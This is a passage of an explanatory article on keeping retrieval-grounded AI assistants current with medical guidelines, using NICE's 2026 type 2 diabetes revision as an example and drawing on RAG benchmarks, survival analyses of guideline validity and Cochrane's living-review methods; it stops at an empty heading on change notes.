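# Keeping retrieval-grounded AI assistants current with methods from living evidence reviews

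## What are retrieval-grounded assistants and living reviews?

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that searches for relevant documents when it receives a question and bases its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A living review is a study of the medical evidence on one question whose authors keep searching for new research after publication and revise the review when that research matters. A retrieval-grounded assistant is only as current as the documents it draws on, and medicine has developed methods for keeping such documents current.

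Suppose a general practitioner in England asks an assistant what to prescribe first for a 50-year-old with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, no heart or kidney disease, no obesity and a low risk of heart attack or stroke. From 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the national guidelines, recommended "standard-release metformin as first-line drug treatment" (metformin is a tablet that lowers blood sugar). On 18 February 2026, NICE revised *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015) to recommend that this patient take modified-release metformin, which tends to be easier on the stomach, plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys remove excess sugar and also protects the heart. The same day, NICE's *Major changes to type 2 diabetes treatment could save thousands of lives* (2026) announced the combination for most people with the disease.

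An assistant that gets the question in March 2026 may still answer only "metformin". The model may have learned that answer in training, from a decade of web pages that repeat it. The answer may also be in the document collection. For example, a French website on vascular medicine hosts a PDF of NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015) as it stood in February 2022, with the same title, reference number and publication date as the current edition. Or the operator may have added the new edition to the collection but left passages from the old one in the searchable copy. A hospital protocol that nobody has revised since 2022 would cause the same error.

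### From the corpus to the answer

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant the team built over NICE's guidelines, with enough detail to follow its design step by step.

An assistant's corpus is the collection of documents it can search. On 16 July 2025 the team downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE and kept the 300 full clinical guidelines, which average 9,611 words each. The total, nearly three million words, was more than any of their models could take in at once, so they used software to split the guidelines into 10,195 passages. The software split the text at headings, then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) into pieces that overlapped by 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. Splitting matters for keeping the assistant current, because the "Last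 updated" line is on a guideline's title page and passages from later pages lose it unless someone attaches it again.

The passages then go into an index, the searchable copy of the corpus. This system has two. The first works on keywords, with a formula called BM25:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

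Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the question word $q_i$ occurs in passage $D$, $|D|$ is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ limit the effects of repetition and length. IDF gives rare words more weight. Among 10,195 passages, a word that occurs in ten has a weight of about 6.9, and one that occurs in 5,000 has a weight of about 0.7.

The second index matches passages to questions by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of 2,048 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar topics. The same model converts the question into a list, and the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. In one of the team's illustrations, a question about dissolving a clot in a leg vein scored 0.95 against the right passage and 0.15 against one on hormone replacement therapy.

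To merge the two rankings, the system gives each passage a score of $\sum_m w_m/(k+\text{rank}_m)$, where $w_m$ is the weight of search method $m$ and $k$ is a constant. With both weights set to 1 and $k=60$, a passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 0.031, higher than the 0.028 for a passage ranked first in one list and thirtieth in the other. A re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question and passage together, then reorders the top 15 passages.

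This scoring does not use dates. The old diabetes recommendation may even have an advantage, because it contains the phrase "first-line drug treatment", which a doctor is likely to type, while the new one is under the heading "Initial medicines" and lacks that phrase.

The language model receives the question and the ten best passages. It is instructed to use only what the passages contain, include their web links as citations, and reply that it found no relevant NICE guideline if nothing fits.

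Those instructions separate two sources of knowledge. Model memory is what training has stored in the model's weights. It has no edition or source attached, and changing it takes more training. Retrieved text is in the prompt, where a user can check it and an operator can replace it. Lewis and colleagues point out that revised guidelines can go into their database without any retraining. But an instruction to ignore memory would suppress any newer recommendation the model had learned, along with invented facts. With its July 2025 corpus, this system would answer the diabetes question with the 2015 recommendation and a genuine NICE link, which would now probably open a page with different advice. Even without such an instruction, an old document can lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without the document.

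### From a trial to a recommendation

The documents in a medical corpus are the product of several steps. A trial compares treatments in one group of patients. A systematic review collects the trials on a question. Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, says they aim to find, appraise and combine all the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance. A guideline panel then weighs the reviews against harms, costs and practicalities and writes recommendations, each a single statement of what to do for a defined group of patients.

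In the diabetes case the panel had meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials statistically. Metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor did better on blood sugar, weight and cardiovascular events than metformin alone or with any other single drug. According to NICE, 123 of 1,000 people not taking an SGLT-2 inhibitor had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within three years, compared with 107 to 115 of 1,000 people taking one. A drawback was genital infections in 10 to 100 people per 1,000. The panel also knew that cheap generic versions of one of the drugs were arriving, so a revision depends on more than new trials.

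Guideline writers need a common way to state how far they trust such evidence. They usually use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *GRADE guidelines 1* (Guyatt, 2011) presented as a framework for both reviews and recommendations. It involves two separate judgements.

Certainty of evidence concerns the estimate of an effect, and has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. High certainty, in the wording of Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), means being "very confident" that the true effect lies close to the estimate. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five grounds for lowering the rating:

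- risk of bias, when the studies have flaws in their conduct;
- inconsistency, when their results disagree;
- indirectness, when their patients or treatments differ from those in question;
- imprecision, when the numbers are too small;
- publication bias, when unwelcome results stay in the drawer.

Three further considerations can raise it, mostly for studies that did not assign treatments at random.

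The strength of a recommendation is how confident the guideline panel is that following it will do more good than harm. GRADE distinguishes strong recommendations from weak or conditional ones, and guideline writers signal the difference with verbs. NICE uses "offer" for stronger recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones, while German guidelines use "shall", "should" and "may". Strength does not depend only on how certain the evidence is. For people who cannot take metformin, the NICE panel acknowledged that the evidence in patients without other illnesses was limited, but still wrote "offer" an SGLT-2 inhibitor. An assistant that replaces "consider" with "prescribe" therefore changes the recommendation, even if it gets every drug name right.

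Each step takes time, and the finished document starts to go out of date at once. Cochrane (2022) cites a study of 100 systematic reviews in which the median time until a review needed an update was 5.5 years. Living methods shorten the wait for updates. Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews* defines a living review as one that is continually updated, which in practice means searching monthly and including important new evidence immediately. *Living evidence and guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), applies a similar approach to guidelines by updating individual recommendations, so a living guideline can keep a few under continual review and leave many unchanged. A topic qualifies if it matters a great deal to clinical decisions, the current recommendation is uncertain in strength or direction, and relevant new evidence is likely soon. Cochrane's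 handbook chapter on updating sets much the same conditions for reviews and adds that the work takes considerable resources.

### Six dates

There is no single answer to whether a document is up to date, because a recommendation and the assistant that repeats it together have at least six dates.

| Date | What happens | In the diabetes example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | The reviewers run their last search | Not on the title page; presumably before the draft of August 2025 |
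| Publication | The text appears | 18 February 2026 for the new recommendation, 2 December 2015 for the guideline as a whole |
| Effective date | The recommendation starts to apply | 18 February 2026, since NICE announced no later start |
| Replacement | A later recommendation takes over | 18 February 2026 for the 2015 advice on metformin |
| Indexing | The operator's software copies the text into the index | 16 July 2025 in the system of Lewis and colleagues |
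| Question | The user asks | Any day, before or after the change |

Publication date, which people usually check first, is nearly useless here because sorting by it would put the 2022 PDF level with the current edition. The labels on individual recommendations are not enough either. NICE tags each recommendation with the year of its last evidence review and adds a second year when the wording changed without one. Software that picks the highest year would therefore treat a recommendation tagged "[2009, amended 2026]" as one of the newest in the document, although the panel last reviewed its evidence in 2009.

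An assistant can also be wrong because it uses guidance too early. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2025) is a draft that the institute released for consultation in August 2025, six months before the final text. A corpus that included it would have supplied advice that did not yet apply and that the panel could still change. Other questions need older guidance. A lawyer who asks in 2026 what a doctor should have prescribed in 2024 needs the recommendation that applied in 2024.

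The date a document was replaced is the easiest to lose, because the replacement comes after the document has been published. The GRADE Working Group handles this well in its *GRADE Handbook*. The group has been replacing the handbook with a new one since 2024, and it puts a notice and a link at the top of each chapter it has rewritten. The stray PDF of the diabetes guideline has no such notice or link.

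### What retrieval gains when the corpus is sound

Retrieval helps a good deal when the right documents are in place. Lewis and colleagues tested the search separately from the answers, using 7,901 questions that a small language model had written, each for a single passage. Keywords alone put the right passage first for 48% of the questions, and embeddings alone did so for 72%. Combining both with the re-ranker raised this to 81%, and the right passage was among the first ten for 99.1%. The test favored the search, since each question came from the wording of the passage it was meant to find. The team also generated no questions from sections headed "Update information", so the test did not cover the part of a guideline that records what has changed.

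To test the answers, the team wrote 70 questions with reference answers, each answerable from a single guideline, and had a language model grade each answer's "faithfulness", the share of its claims that the source text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.348 without retrieval and 0.995 with it, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.596 and 0.993. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.883 with a web search limited to NICE's own site and 0.991 with the purpose-built index. Seven clinicians then marked two models' retrieval-backed answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy, and each clinician judged on average one of its answers unsafe, usually because it left out a detail such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The clinicians saw no answers produced without retrieval, so the evidence that retrieval improved the answers comes only from the automated grading. Faithfulness also measures only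 agreement with the source, so an answer that accurately repeated the 2015 advice on metformin would get full marks. The team acknowledges that the system cannot verify what it retrieves and would repeat an error in a guideline.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of retrieval more cleanly by using each model as its own control. They wrote 50 questions on the German national guideline for oral cavity cancer, which is rated S3, the country's highest methodological class. Five models answered each question once with the five best-matching passages and once without. An automated judge, which was not given the condition, compared the answers with reference answers drawn from the guideline. With retrieval, the share of answers containing hallucinations (invented specifics, or claims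 that contradicted the reference or established knowledge) fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Mistral Small 3.2, the weakest model, gained 0.94 points, while GPT-5 gained 0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The search found the right section among its five passages 92% of the time.

The result relies heavily on the judge because the human comparison failed. Three surgeons also rated the answers with the citations removed, but they could still tell which ones came from retrieval 98.5% of the time. Their hallucination counts also varied widely between rounds. In an earlier round of 900 answers from six systems, they flagged only 1% to 11% per system, and the assistant with the guideline did worse than three models without it. In the later round, their overall rate was close to the judge's. The starting figure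 of 42% therefore depends heavily on how strictly hallucinations are counted. The direction of the change is more certain, since it recurred on 25 further questions (32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about a second guideline (40% to 4%), though with the same judge.

Vollmer and colleagues expect the accuracy advantage to shrink as models improve, and see the ability to trace each statement to a particular version of a guideline as the lasting benefit. They ran their paired experiment in July 2026 using a guideline version from March 2021. Their reference answers come from that version, so a model that had learned a newer recommendation in training could have lost marks for giving it.

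## How fast do medical recommendations go out of date?

The oral cancer guideline that Vollmer and colleagues gave their models was more than five years old when they ran the test. Since 2001, researchers have measured how much of a medical document that old is still valid. They do this with survival analysis, the method cancer researchers use to estimate how long patients live.

### Lifespans of documents

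In a cancer study, each patient enters at diagnosis, and researchers record who dies and when. For a guideline, the clock starts at publication or at the last literature search, and "death" is the moment when new evidence makes a revision necessary. Some documents are still valid when the study ends, so nobody knows their full lifespan. Leaving them out would make lifespans look too short, because they are the ones that last. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes them for as long as the researchers observed them:

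$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share still valid at time $t$, $d_i$ is the number of documents that expire at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were valid and under observation just before. Suppose a team follows ten guidelines. One expires after a year, so the estimate is 90%. At 18 months the team stops observing two others, both still valid. At two years one of the remaining seven expires, and the estimate falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. Counting two expiries among ten would give 80%.

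The estimated share of documents still valid starts at 100% and falls in steps over time. The median lifespan is the time at which this share reaches 50%, so there is no median if it never falls that far. The yearly hazard is the share of documents valid at the start of a year that expire during that year.

Someone has to decide when a recommendation is out of date. Outside experts can compare it with new studies, researchers can apply statistical rules, or the guideline panel can settle the question by publishing a new edition. The choice of method explains much of the difference between the lifespans reported below.

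### Signals that a review is out of date

The most explicit rules for when a review needs updating come from the study behind the 5.5-year figure that Cochrane cites. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues looked for newer evidence that would justify updating 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005, each of which pooled trials of a drug, device or procedure. They published the rules separately in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007).

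To find qualitative signals, the team compared the review's conclusion with the wording in newer sources: a pivotal trial, a meta-analysis with at least one new trial, a practice guideline or a major textbook. A trial counted as pivotal if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier one, or if it appeared in one of the five leading general medical journals. The team placed every conclusion on a five-point scale from definitely effective through uncertain to definitely ineffective. They put "promising", "likely" and "possibly" at the same point so that a change of phrasing alone would not count as a signal.

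Some signals were potentially invalidating, meaning that one would no longer want clinicians to act on the review:

- the conclusion moves by at least two points on the scale, for example from uncertain to definitely effective;
- new evidence of harm outweighs the benefit;
- another treatment proves so much better that doctors would prefer it in most settings.

Other signals were major changes, which affect decisions without overturning the review:

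- the conclusion moves by one point;
- the treatment turns out to work in a wider group of patients;
- an important caveat appears, for example that the benefit does not last;
- a trial or meta-analysis that falls short of the requirements for a newer source reaches an opposing result.

NICE's switch from metformin alone to metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor resembles the superior-treatment signal. Nothing had shown that metformin failed to work.

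For the quantitative signals, the team added the new trials to the old pooled result and recalculated. It considered only the review's primary outcomes and deaths. A result that gained or lost statistical significance counted, unless both p-values lay between 0.04 and 0.06, where a tiny shift can tip the verdict. So did a change of at least half in the size of the effect:

$$\frac{\text{RRR}_{\text{new}}}{\text{RRR}_{\text{old}}}\le 0.5\quad\text{or}\quad\ge 1.5$$

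RRR is the relative risk reduction. If a review reported that a treatment cut deaths by 30% and the updated figure is 10%, the ratio is 0.33 and the review needs an update. The team also tested whether the old and new estimates differed significantly, but no review met that criterion.

*Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* (2007) includes a case that met several criteria for updating. In 2001, a Cochrane review concluded that albumin, a blood protein that hospitals give as a fluid, raised the risk of death in critically ill patients by 68%. Three years later, a trial with 6,933 patients, compared with 219 in the largest earlier trial, found no difference in deaths. Adding it reduced the pooled increase in risk to 4%, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

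Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% of reviews had one within two years of publication and 15% within one year. For 7%, the signal appeared before the review was published. Only eight reviews had a potentially invalidating signal, so most of the 57 needed revision but their main conclusions still held.

### Whole guidelines

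*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) was the first study of this kind and assessed 17 US guidelines still in circulation. The team surveyed 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not decide on one. The team estimated that 90% of the guidelines were still valid at 3.6 years and about half at 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6), and advised checking guidelines every three years.

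Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2014) found almost the same in a survival analysis of NICE's guidelines. The median time before a guideline went out of date was 60 months (51 to 69), and about 86% of guidelines were still current after three years.

Both curves are flat at first and then steep. If guidelines expired at a steady rate with a median of 5.8 years, a tenth of them would be outdated after 11 months, far sooner than the 3.6 years that Shekelle and colleagues estimated. A steady rate with NICE's median would leave 66% current after three years. The late drop is probably due in part to counting whole guidelines, since one outdated recommendation among dozens rarely makes a whole guideline outdated. The inspection schedule may also contribute, because NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication and would have recorded an earlier expiry only if somebody had noticed it. The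 US curve is based on only 17 guidelines, 13 of which expired.

### Single recommendations

An assistant retrieves passages, so its answers depend on individual recommendations. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, a Spanish team (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2015) examined 113 recommendations drawn at random from four national guidelines on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and the prevention of further strokes. The team updated the original literature searches, which produced 39,136 references covering about four years. Two clinicians and a methodologist then identified 69 "key" references, those that could trigger an update. These affected 25 recommendations: three on depression, eight on obesity and seven each on prostate cancer and stroke.

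The survival analysis measured time from the original search and counted a recommendation as expired from the date its first key reference was published. After one year, 92.0% of the recommendations were still valid, falling to 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The table applies these shares to a corpus of 1,000 recommendations.

| Years since the search | Still valid | Outdated so far | Newly outdated that year | Yearly hazard | Chance that five recommendations are all valid |
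|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920 | 80 | 80 | 8.0% | 66% |
| 2 | 857 | 143 | 63 | 6.8% | 46% |
| 3 | 813 | 187 | 44 | 5.1% | 36% |
| 4 | 778 | 222 | 35 | 4.3% | 29% |

The yearly hazard is the number of recommendations newly outdated divided by the number valid at the start of the year, so for the second year it is 63/920, or 6.8%. By the fourth year it has fallen by almost half from its first-year level. This suggests that a recommendation that has lasted three years is less likely than a new one to go out of date in the next twelve months, but the evidence is weak. The percentages imply that about nine, seven, five and four of the 113 recommendations went out of date in years one to four. A constant hazard of about 6% would produce roughly seven, six, six and six, and chance could easily account for the difference. In the reviews that Shojania and colleagues studied, the rate rose instead,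 with 4% having a signal in the first year after the end of the search and another 7% in the second.

The 95% confidence interval for the share of recommendations still current after one year is 86.9% to 97.0%, so 30 to 131 recommendations in a corpus of 1,000 could be outdated by then.

Many answers combine several recommendations. A question about care after a stroke might draw on separate advice about blood pressure, cholesterol, clot prevention, smoking and surgery on the neck arteries. If each is valid with probability $S(t)$, independently of the others, all five are valid with probability $S(t)^5$. After three years that is $0.813^5$, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one is outdated. After four years the chance is 71%.

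The calculation assumes that recommendations expire independently. Recommendations from one guideline are not fully independent, since they share a search date and one large trial can affect several of them. If all five always expired together, the chance that some of the advice would be outdated after four years would be 22%, the same as for a single recommendation. The true figure for advice from one guideline is probably between 22% and 71%.

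Only one outdated recommendation, on drug treatment of depression, changed direction. Of the 69 key references, 46 changed the certainty of the evidence behind a recommendation. An assistant with a four-year-old copy of these guidelines would therefore mostly have given doctors advice in the right direction, while misstating how certain the evidence was or, in some cases, which patients the advice covered.

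Cardiology guidelines show a similar pattern. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. They traced 619 class I recommendations, the strongest kind, which state that doctors should use a treatment or procedure. The next edition retained 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%. The median gap between editions was six years, according to a physician's commentary on KevinMD (2014), which implies a loss of nearly 4% a year. That is slower than in the Spanish sample, as one would expect when a recommendation counts as expired only after a panel has rewritten it. The loss also includes omissions, and a panel can omit advice that is still sound.

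Retention varied widely between guidelines. One kept 94.1% of its class I recommendations and another kept 15.4%, although the second figure appears to represent two out of 13 and has a confidence interval from 2% to 45%. Recommendations with stronger evidence were more likely to be kept. Panels retained 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. Opinion is still the most common basis. According to *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, which covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, 46% of recommendations rest on expert opinion and 14% on the highest level of evidence.

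### NICE's COVID-19 guidelines

McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed the largest cohort, 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 living guidelines on COVID-19, from March 2020, when the field was very new, to August 2022. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week. The median lifespan was 739 days. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, and a quarter of them lasted no more than 161 days, while the median for other treatments, such as breathing support, was 775 days. Across all types, NICE updated or withdrew recommendations at a rate of 0.56 per recommendation per year, about nine times the Spanish rate.

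But the two rates measure different events. McFarlane and colleagues counted every update or withdrawal as the end of a recommendation, and treated the revised text as a new one. Of the 954 endings, 163 were minor, such as a repaired link or a clearer phrase. The 791 major ones included new meta-analyses that left the wording unchanged and recommendations that NICE merged into another guideline. Half of all recommendations had ended by day 739 and three-quarters by day 781. The many endings in those six weeks seem to reflect NICE withdrawing whole blocks of pandemic advice more than evidence accumulating. More than half the cohort, 620 recommendations, concerned how to organise services, and the team notes that withdrawal was common among these.

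The study seems to contradict the cardiology findings on strength of evidence. Recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. The two results can both be true, because several agreeing trials make a surprise less likely in a settled field, while in a new field the questions that already have trials are the ones on which more trials will soon report. An operator who wants to know which documents will expire soonest would then learn more from the pace of research on a question than from the certainty rating alone. The Spanish sample supports this, since recommendations linked to many new studies were the most likely to need an update and their strength rating made no difference.

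### Age at publication

A document that appears today may rest on a search that is years old. Shojania and colleagues found a median of 1.4 years between a review's final search and its entry in the databases, which explains how 7% could already be out of date when they appeared. Cochrane reviews were faster, at 0.6 years from search to publication. Beller, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, found a median delay of 8.0 months in 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011, with a maximum of almost four years. Only 47% gave the search date in the abstract. The delay is longer in the social sciences. According to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, half of the reviews from Campbell, a network that covers fields such as social welfare, appeared more than two years after the last search.

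Standards allow much of the delay between a review's literature search and its publication. *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*, the protocol of a new study of these delays, lists the current limits. Cochrane requires a search within 12 months before publication and prefers one within six. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for rating the quality of reviews, accepts 24 months.

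Guidelines add further delay because the panel starts work after the literature search. Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025) studied 49 German guidelines for patients in *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*. The median time from the literature search was 25 months to the professional guideline and 36 months to the patient version. If German recommendations aged like the Spanish ones, about 14% would be outdated when the professional guideline appeared and about 19% when the patient version did. Interviews in the same study suggest this is easy to overlook, since most of the people who produce the patient versions considered them up to date.

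### How firm the figures are

Most of these cohorts are old, and none is a random sample of medicine. The US guidelines date from the 1990s, and the Spanish ones from 2008 and 2009. Shojania and colleagues drew their reviews from *ACP Journal Club*, a digest that selects studies for their importance to practice, so the topics were probably more actively researched than average. A sample of four guidelines is too small to represent a national programme, let alone all specialties.

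The judgements behind the curves are a bigger weakness. In the Spanish study, clinicians and the methodologist barely agreed on which references were key. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.1 and 0.2, and they settled differences by discussion. Shojania and colleagues had explicit rules but no topic specialists. In *Assessment of a Method To Detect Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, however, Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen checked whether reviews that a surveillance team had flagged as outdated changed their conclusions in the next edition. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.74, so trained judges who follow a fixed method can do much better than the Spanish figures suggest.

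Stricter definitions of expiry produce far smaller numbers. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, of which 293 had an update with a new search by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome, eight (about 4%) changed the conclusion. More than half of the 204 added no new trial to that analysis. The 4% excludes reviews that nobody updated, some of which could be badly outdated.

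Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, used an even stricter definition, counting a change as a reversal only if the new edition recommended against the old practice without replacing it. They compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics, published by 20 medical societies between 1990 and 2019, and found 11 reversals. In 2010, for example, a European society supported early use of thiopurines, drugs that suppress the immune system, for some patients with Crohn's disease. It advised against this in 2016, after a trial found more side effects and no clear benefit. The 2026 change in diabetes treatment would not count as a reversal, because it kept metformin and added a second drug, but an assistant that missed the change would give a patient worse advice.

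Newer data on ordinary recommendations are scarce. The COVID-19 study is recent but unusual, and *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* measures how long reviews wait for an update, not how long they stay valid. Of 8,141 reviews of treatments, 63% had never been updated, and the rest had waited a median of 57 months for an update. Some of the reviews never updated answer questions that research has settled, but the count doesn't separate these from the neglected ones.

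### What a median leaves out

A median lifespan of five or six years is a poor guide to how soon recommendations start to expire, because some may expire much faster than the rest. If 200 of the 1,000 Spanish recommendations concerned fast-moving treatments and 30% of those still valid expired each year, while the other 800 expired at 2.5% a year, about 920, 859, 810 and 771 would still be valid after one, two, three and four years. That matches the Spanish curve almost exactly. The median lifespan would be more than 18 years for the whole collection but just under two for the fast-moving group. The share of valid recommendations expiring each year would also fall over time, even though neither group's rate changes, because the short-lived recommendations drop out first.

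This split is only one of many that fit. A uniform hazard of 6% a year also comes within three percentage points of every Spanish figure, and it implies a median lifespan of 11 years. The observed curve ends with 77.8% of recommendations still current, so it has no median, and its four points are too few to show whether a small group of recommendations accounts for most of the expiries. Evidence from elsewhere favours uneven rates of expiry, since the figures for cardiology guidelines range from 15% to 94% and NICE's drug recommendations are short-lived.

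Some of the most serious changes also came early. In the 2007 study, at least six of the eight reviews with invalidating signals had them within three years. A 1996 meta-analysis concluded that calcium supplements cut the odds of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, by 62%. The following year, a trial about four times as large as any before it found no significant benefit, and the pooled reduction fell to 21%. A 2001 review endorsed interferon with ribavirin for chronic hepatitis C. Within 11 months, a newer form of interferon had proved better, clearing the virus in 56% of patients compared with 44% for the older form.

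Reviews with certain features tended to go out of date sooner. At any given time, reviews on cardiovascular topics were 2.7 times as likely as others to acquire a signal, and reviews whose trials had inconsistent results were about twice as likely. But no feature of the original review significantly predicted a signal within the first two years, and Shojania and colleagues concluded that watching for new evidence was more promising than using reviews' characteristics to guess which would go out of date early.

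## How do living-review groups decide when to search and update?

Living-review groups decide in advance how often to search and which findings justify a revision. On 10 November 2026, Cochrane added a chapter on living reviews, Chapter 21, to its handbook for review authors. It covers what makes a review "living", when the approach is appropriate and which methods to use. Cochrane (2019) had already published a working procedure after trying it out on five pilot reviews, and the long-running Cochrane review of e-cigarettes follows that procedure.

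### Which questions to keep under watch

Cochrane suggests checks for each of the three conditions for living mode: an important question, uncertain evidence and new studies on the way. Downloads and citations of an existing review show how much people rely on it. A GRADE rating of high certainty counts against living mode, because such conclusions seldom change. Trial registries, conference programmes and correspondence with researchers show which studies are coming. The group also needs a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people who can screen new records every month.

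E-cigarettes for quitting smoking met all three conditions. Smoking is the leading preventable cause of illness and death. The few existing trials had tested outdated devices, so the evidence for most outcomes was of low or very low certainty, and several new trials were under way. The Cochrane review was first published in 2014 and became a living review in 2020.

Experts who run living guidelines apply the conditions more loosely. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, surveyed the clinicians behind Australia's stroke guideline, which has been living since 2018. The 33 who took part, about a third of those invited, gave 57 assessments covering half of the guideline's 88 topics. In 86% of the assessments, the expert wanted to keep updating the topic continually, although only nine topics met all three conditions according to at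 least one assessor. The experts also disagreed about what "continual" means. They favoured monthly searches in 5% of assessments, quarterly searches in 25% and yearly searches in 30%. These clinicians would have to read the new studies themselves, and their comments suggest that workload influenced the intervals they chose.

### One cycle of the e-cigarette review

Searching and revising need separate schedules because a search takes much less work than a new version. Cochrane requires its living reviews to search every month but considers it unfeasible to publish a new version that often. A 2017 Cochrane workshop report includes a proposal that authors look for studies continually but add them only when they affect the certainty of the evidence. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024) describe how the e-cigarette team does this in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic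 review*.

On the first working day of each month, saved searches run automatically in three databases and return only the records added since the last run. The team also checks Cochrane's register of trials and writes to investigators whose trials are due to finish. Within a week, two researchers independently screen the titles, abstracts and full texts. They label each eligible paper as a new study, an ongoing trial or a further report of a known study. Each month's results stay in a separate batch, so the next search can run while the team prepares an update.

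Two people then extract the data from every new study and assess its risk of bias, even if no update is planned. The team uses this work to judge whether all the studies found since the last published version would together change a conclusion. It considers them together because ten small trials can shift a result that none of them would shift alone.

If a new study points the other way, or the current estimate is imprecise, the team can add the study to the meta-analysis and look at the result. The standard calculation weights each study by its precision:

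$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the logarithm of the risk ratio in study $i$, and $SE_i$ is its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the result is. The latest version of the review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), compares e-cigarettes with and without nicotine in seven trials. People who got nicotine were 1.34 times as likely to quit (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.70). Suppose a new trial finds a ratio of 0.95 (0.68 to 1.33). The existing evidence has a weight of about 69 and the new trial about 34, so the pooled ratio falls to 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), and the interval now includes 1, which means no effect. The reviewers had already lowered the certainty of this result to moderate because of imprecision, and would have to consider lowering it again.

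*Interventions for quitting vaping*, a sister review, gives the triggers for an update in their current wording. Any one of three changes is enough:

- a change in the direction or clinical significance of the findings for at least one outcome;
- a change in the certainty of at least one outcome;
- the arrival of studies on new settings, populations, interventions, comparisons or outcomes.

For the e-cigarette team, the first trial in pregnant women would fall under the last of these, even if its results matched those of all the other trials.

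After a trigger, the team alerts its co-authors and editors, highlights the changed text so that they can review it quickly, and aims to publish within three months of the search that prompted the update. According to Butler and colleagues, studies that turn up once an update is under way normally wait for the next one. But the team stops the update if new evidence would change the certainty or direction of the result on quitting, reveal a new serious harm, or turn the overall result on serious harms unfavourable. These stopping rules apply only to the three main comparisons.

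By the time Butler and colleagues described the process, the team had run 30 monthly searches and published three updates, about one for every ten searches. The 2025 version took longer than the target, with the last search on 1 March and publication on 10 November. It added 14 studies, bringing the total to 104 with 30,366 participants. It reports high-certainty evidence that more people quit smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes (about nine in 100) than with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum (about six in 100).

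Even a carefully maintained review can be inconsistent. The abstract gives a risk ratio of 1.55 for that comparison, but the summary table gives 1.51 for the same nine trials and 2,703 participants. An assistant's answer would depend on which passage it retrieved.

### Change notes and version records

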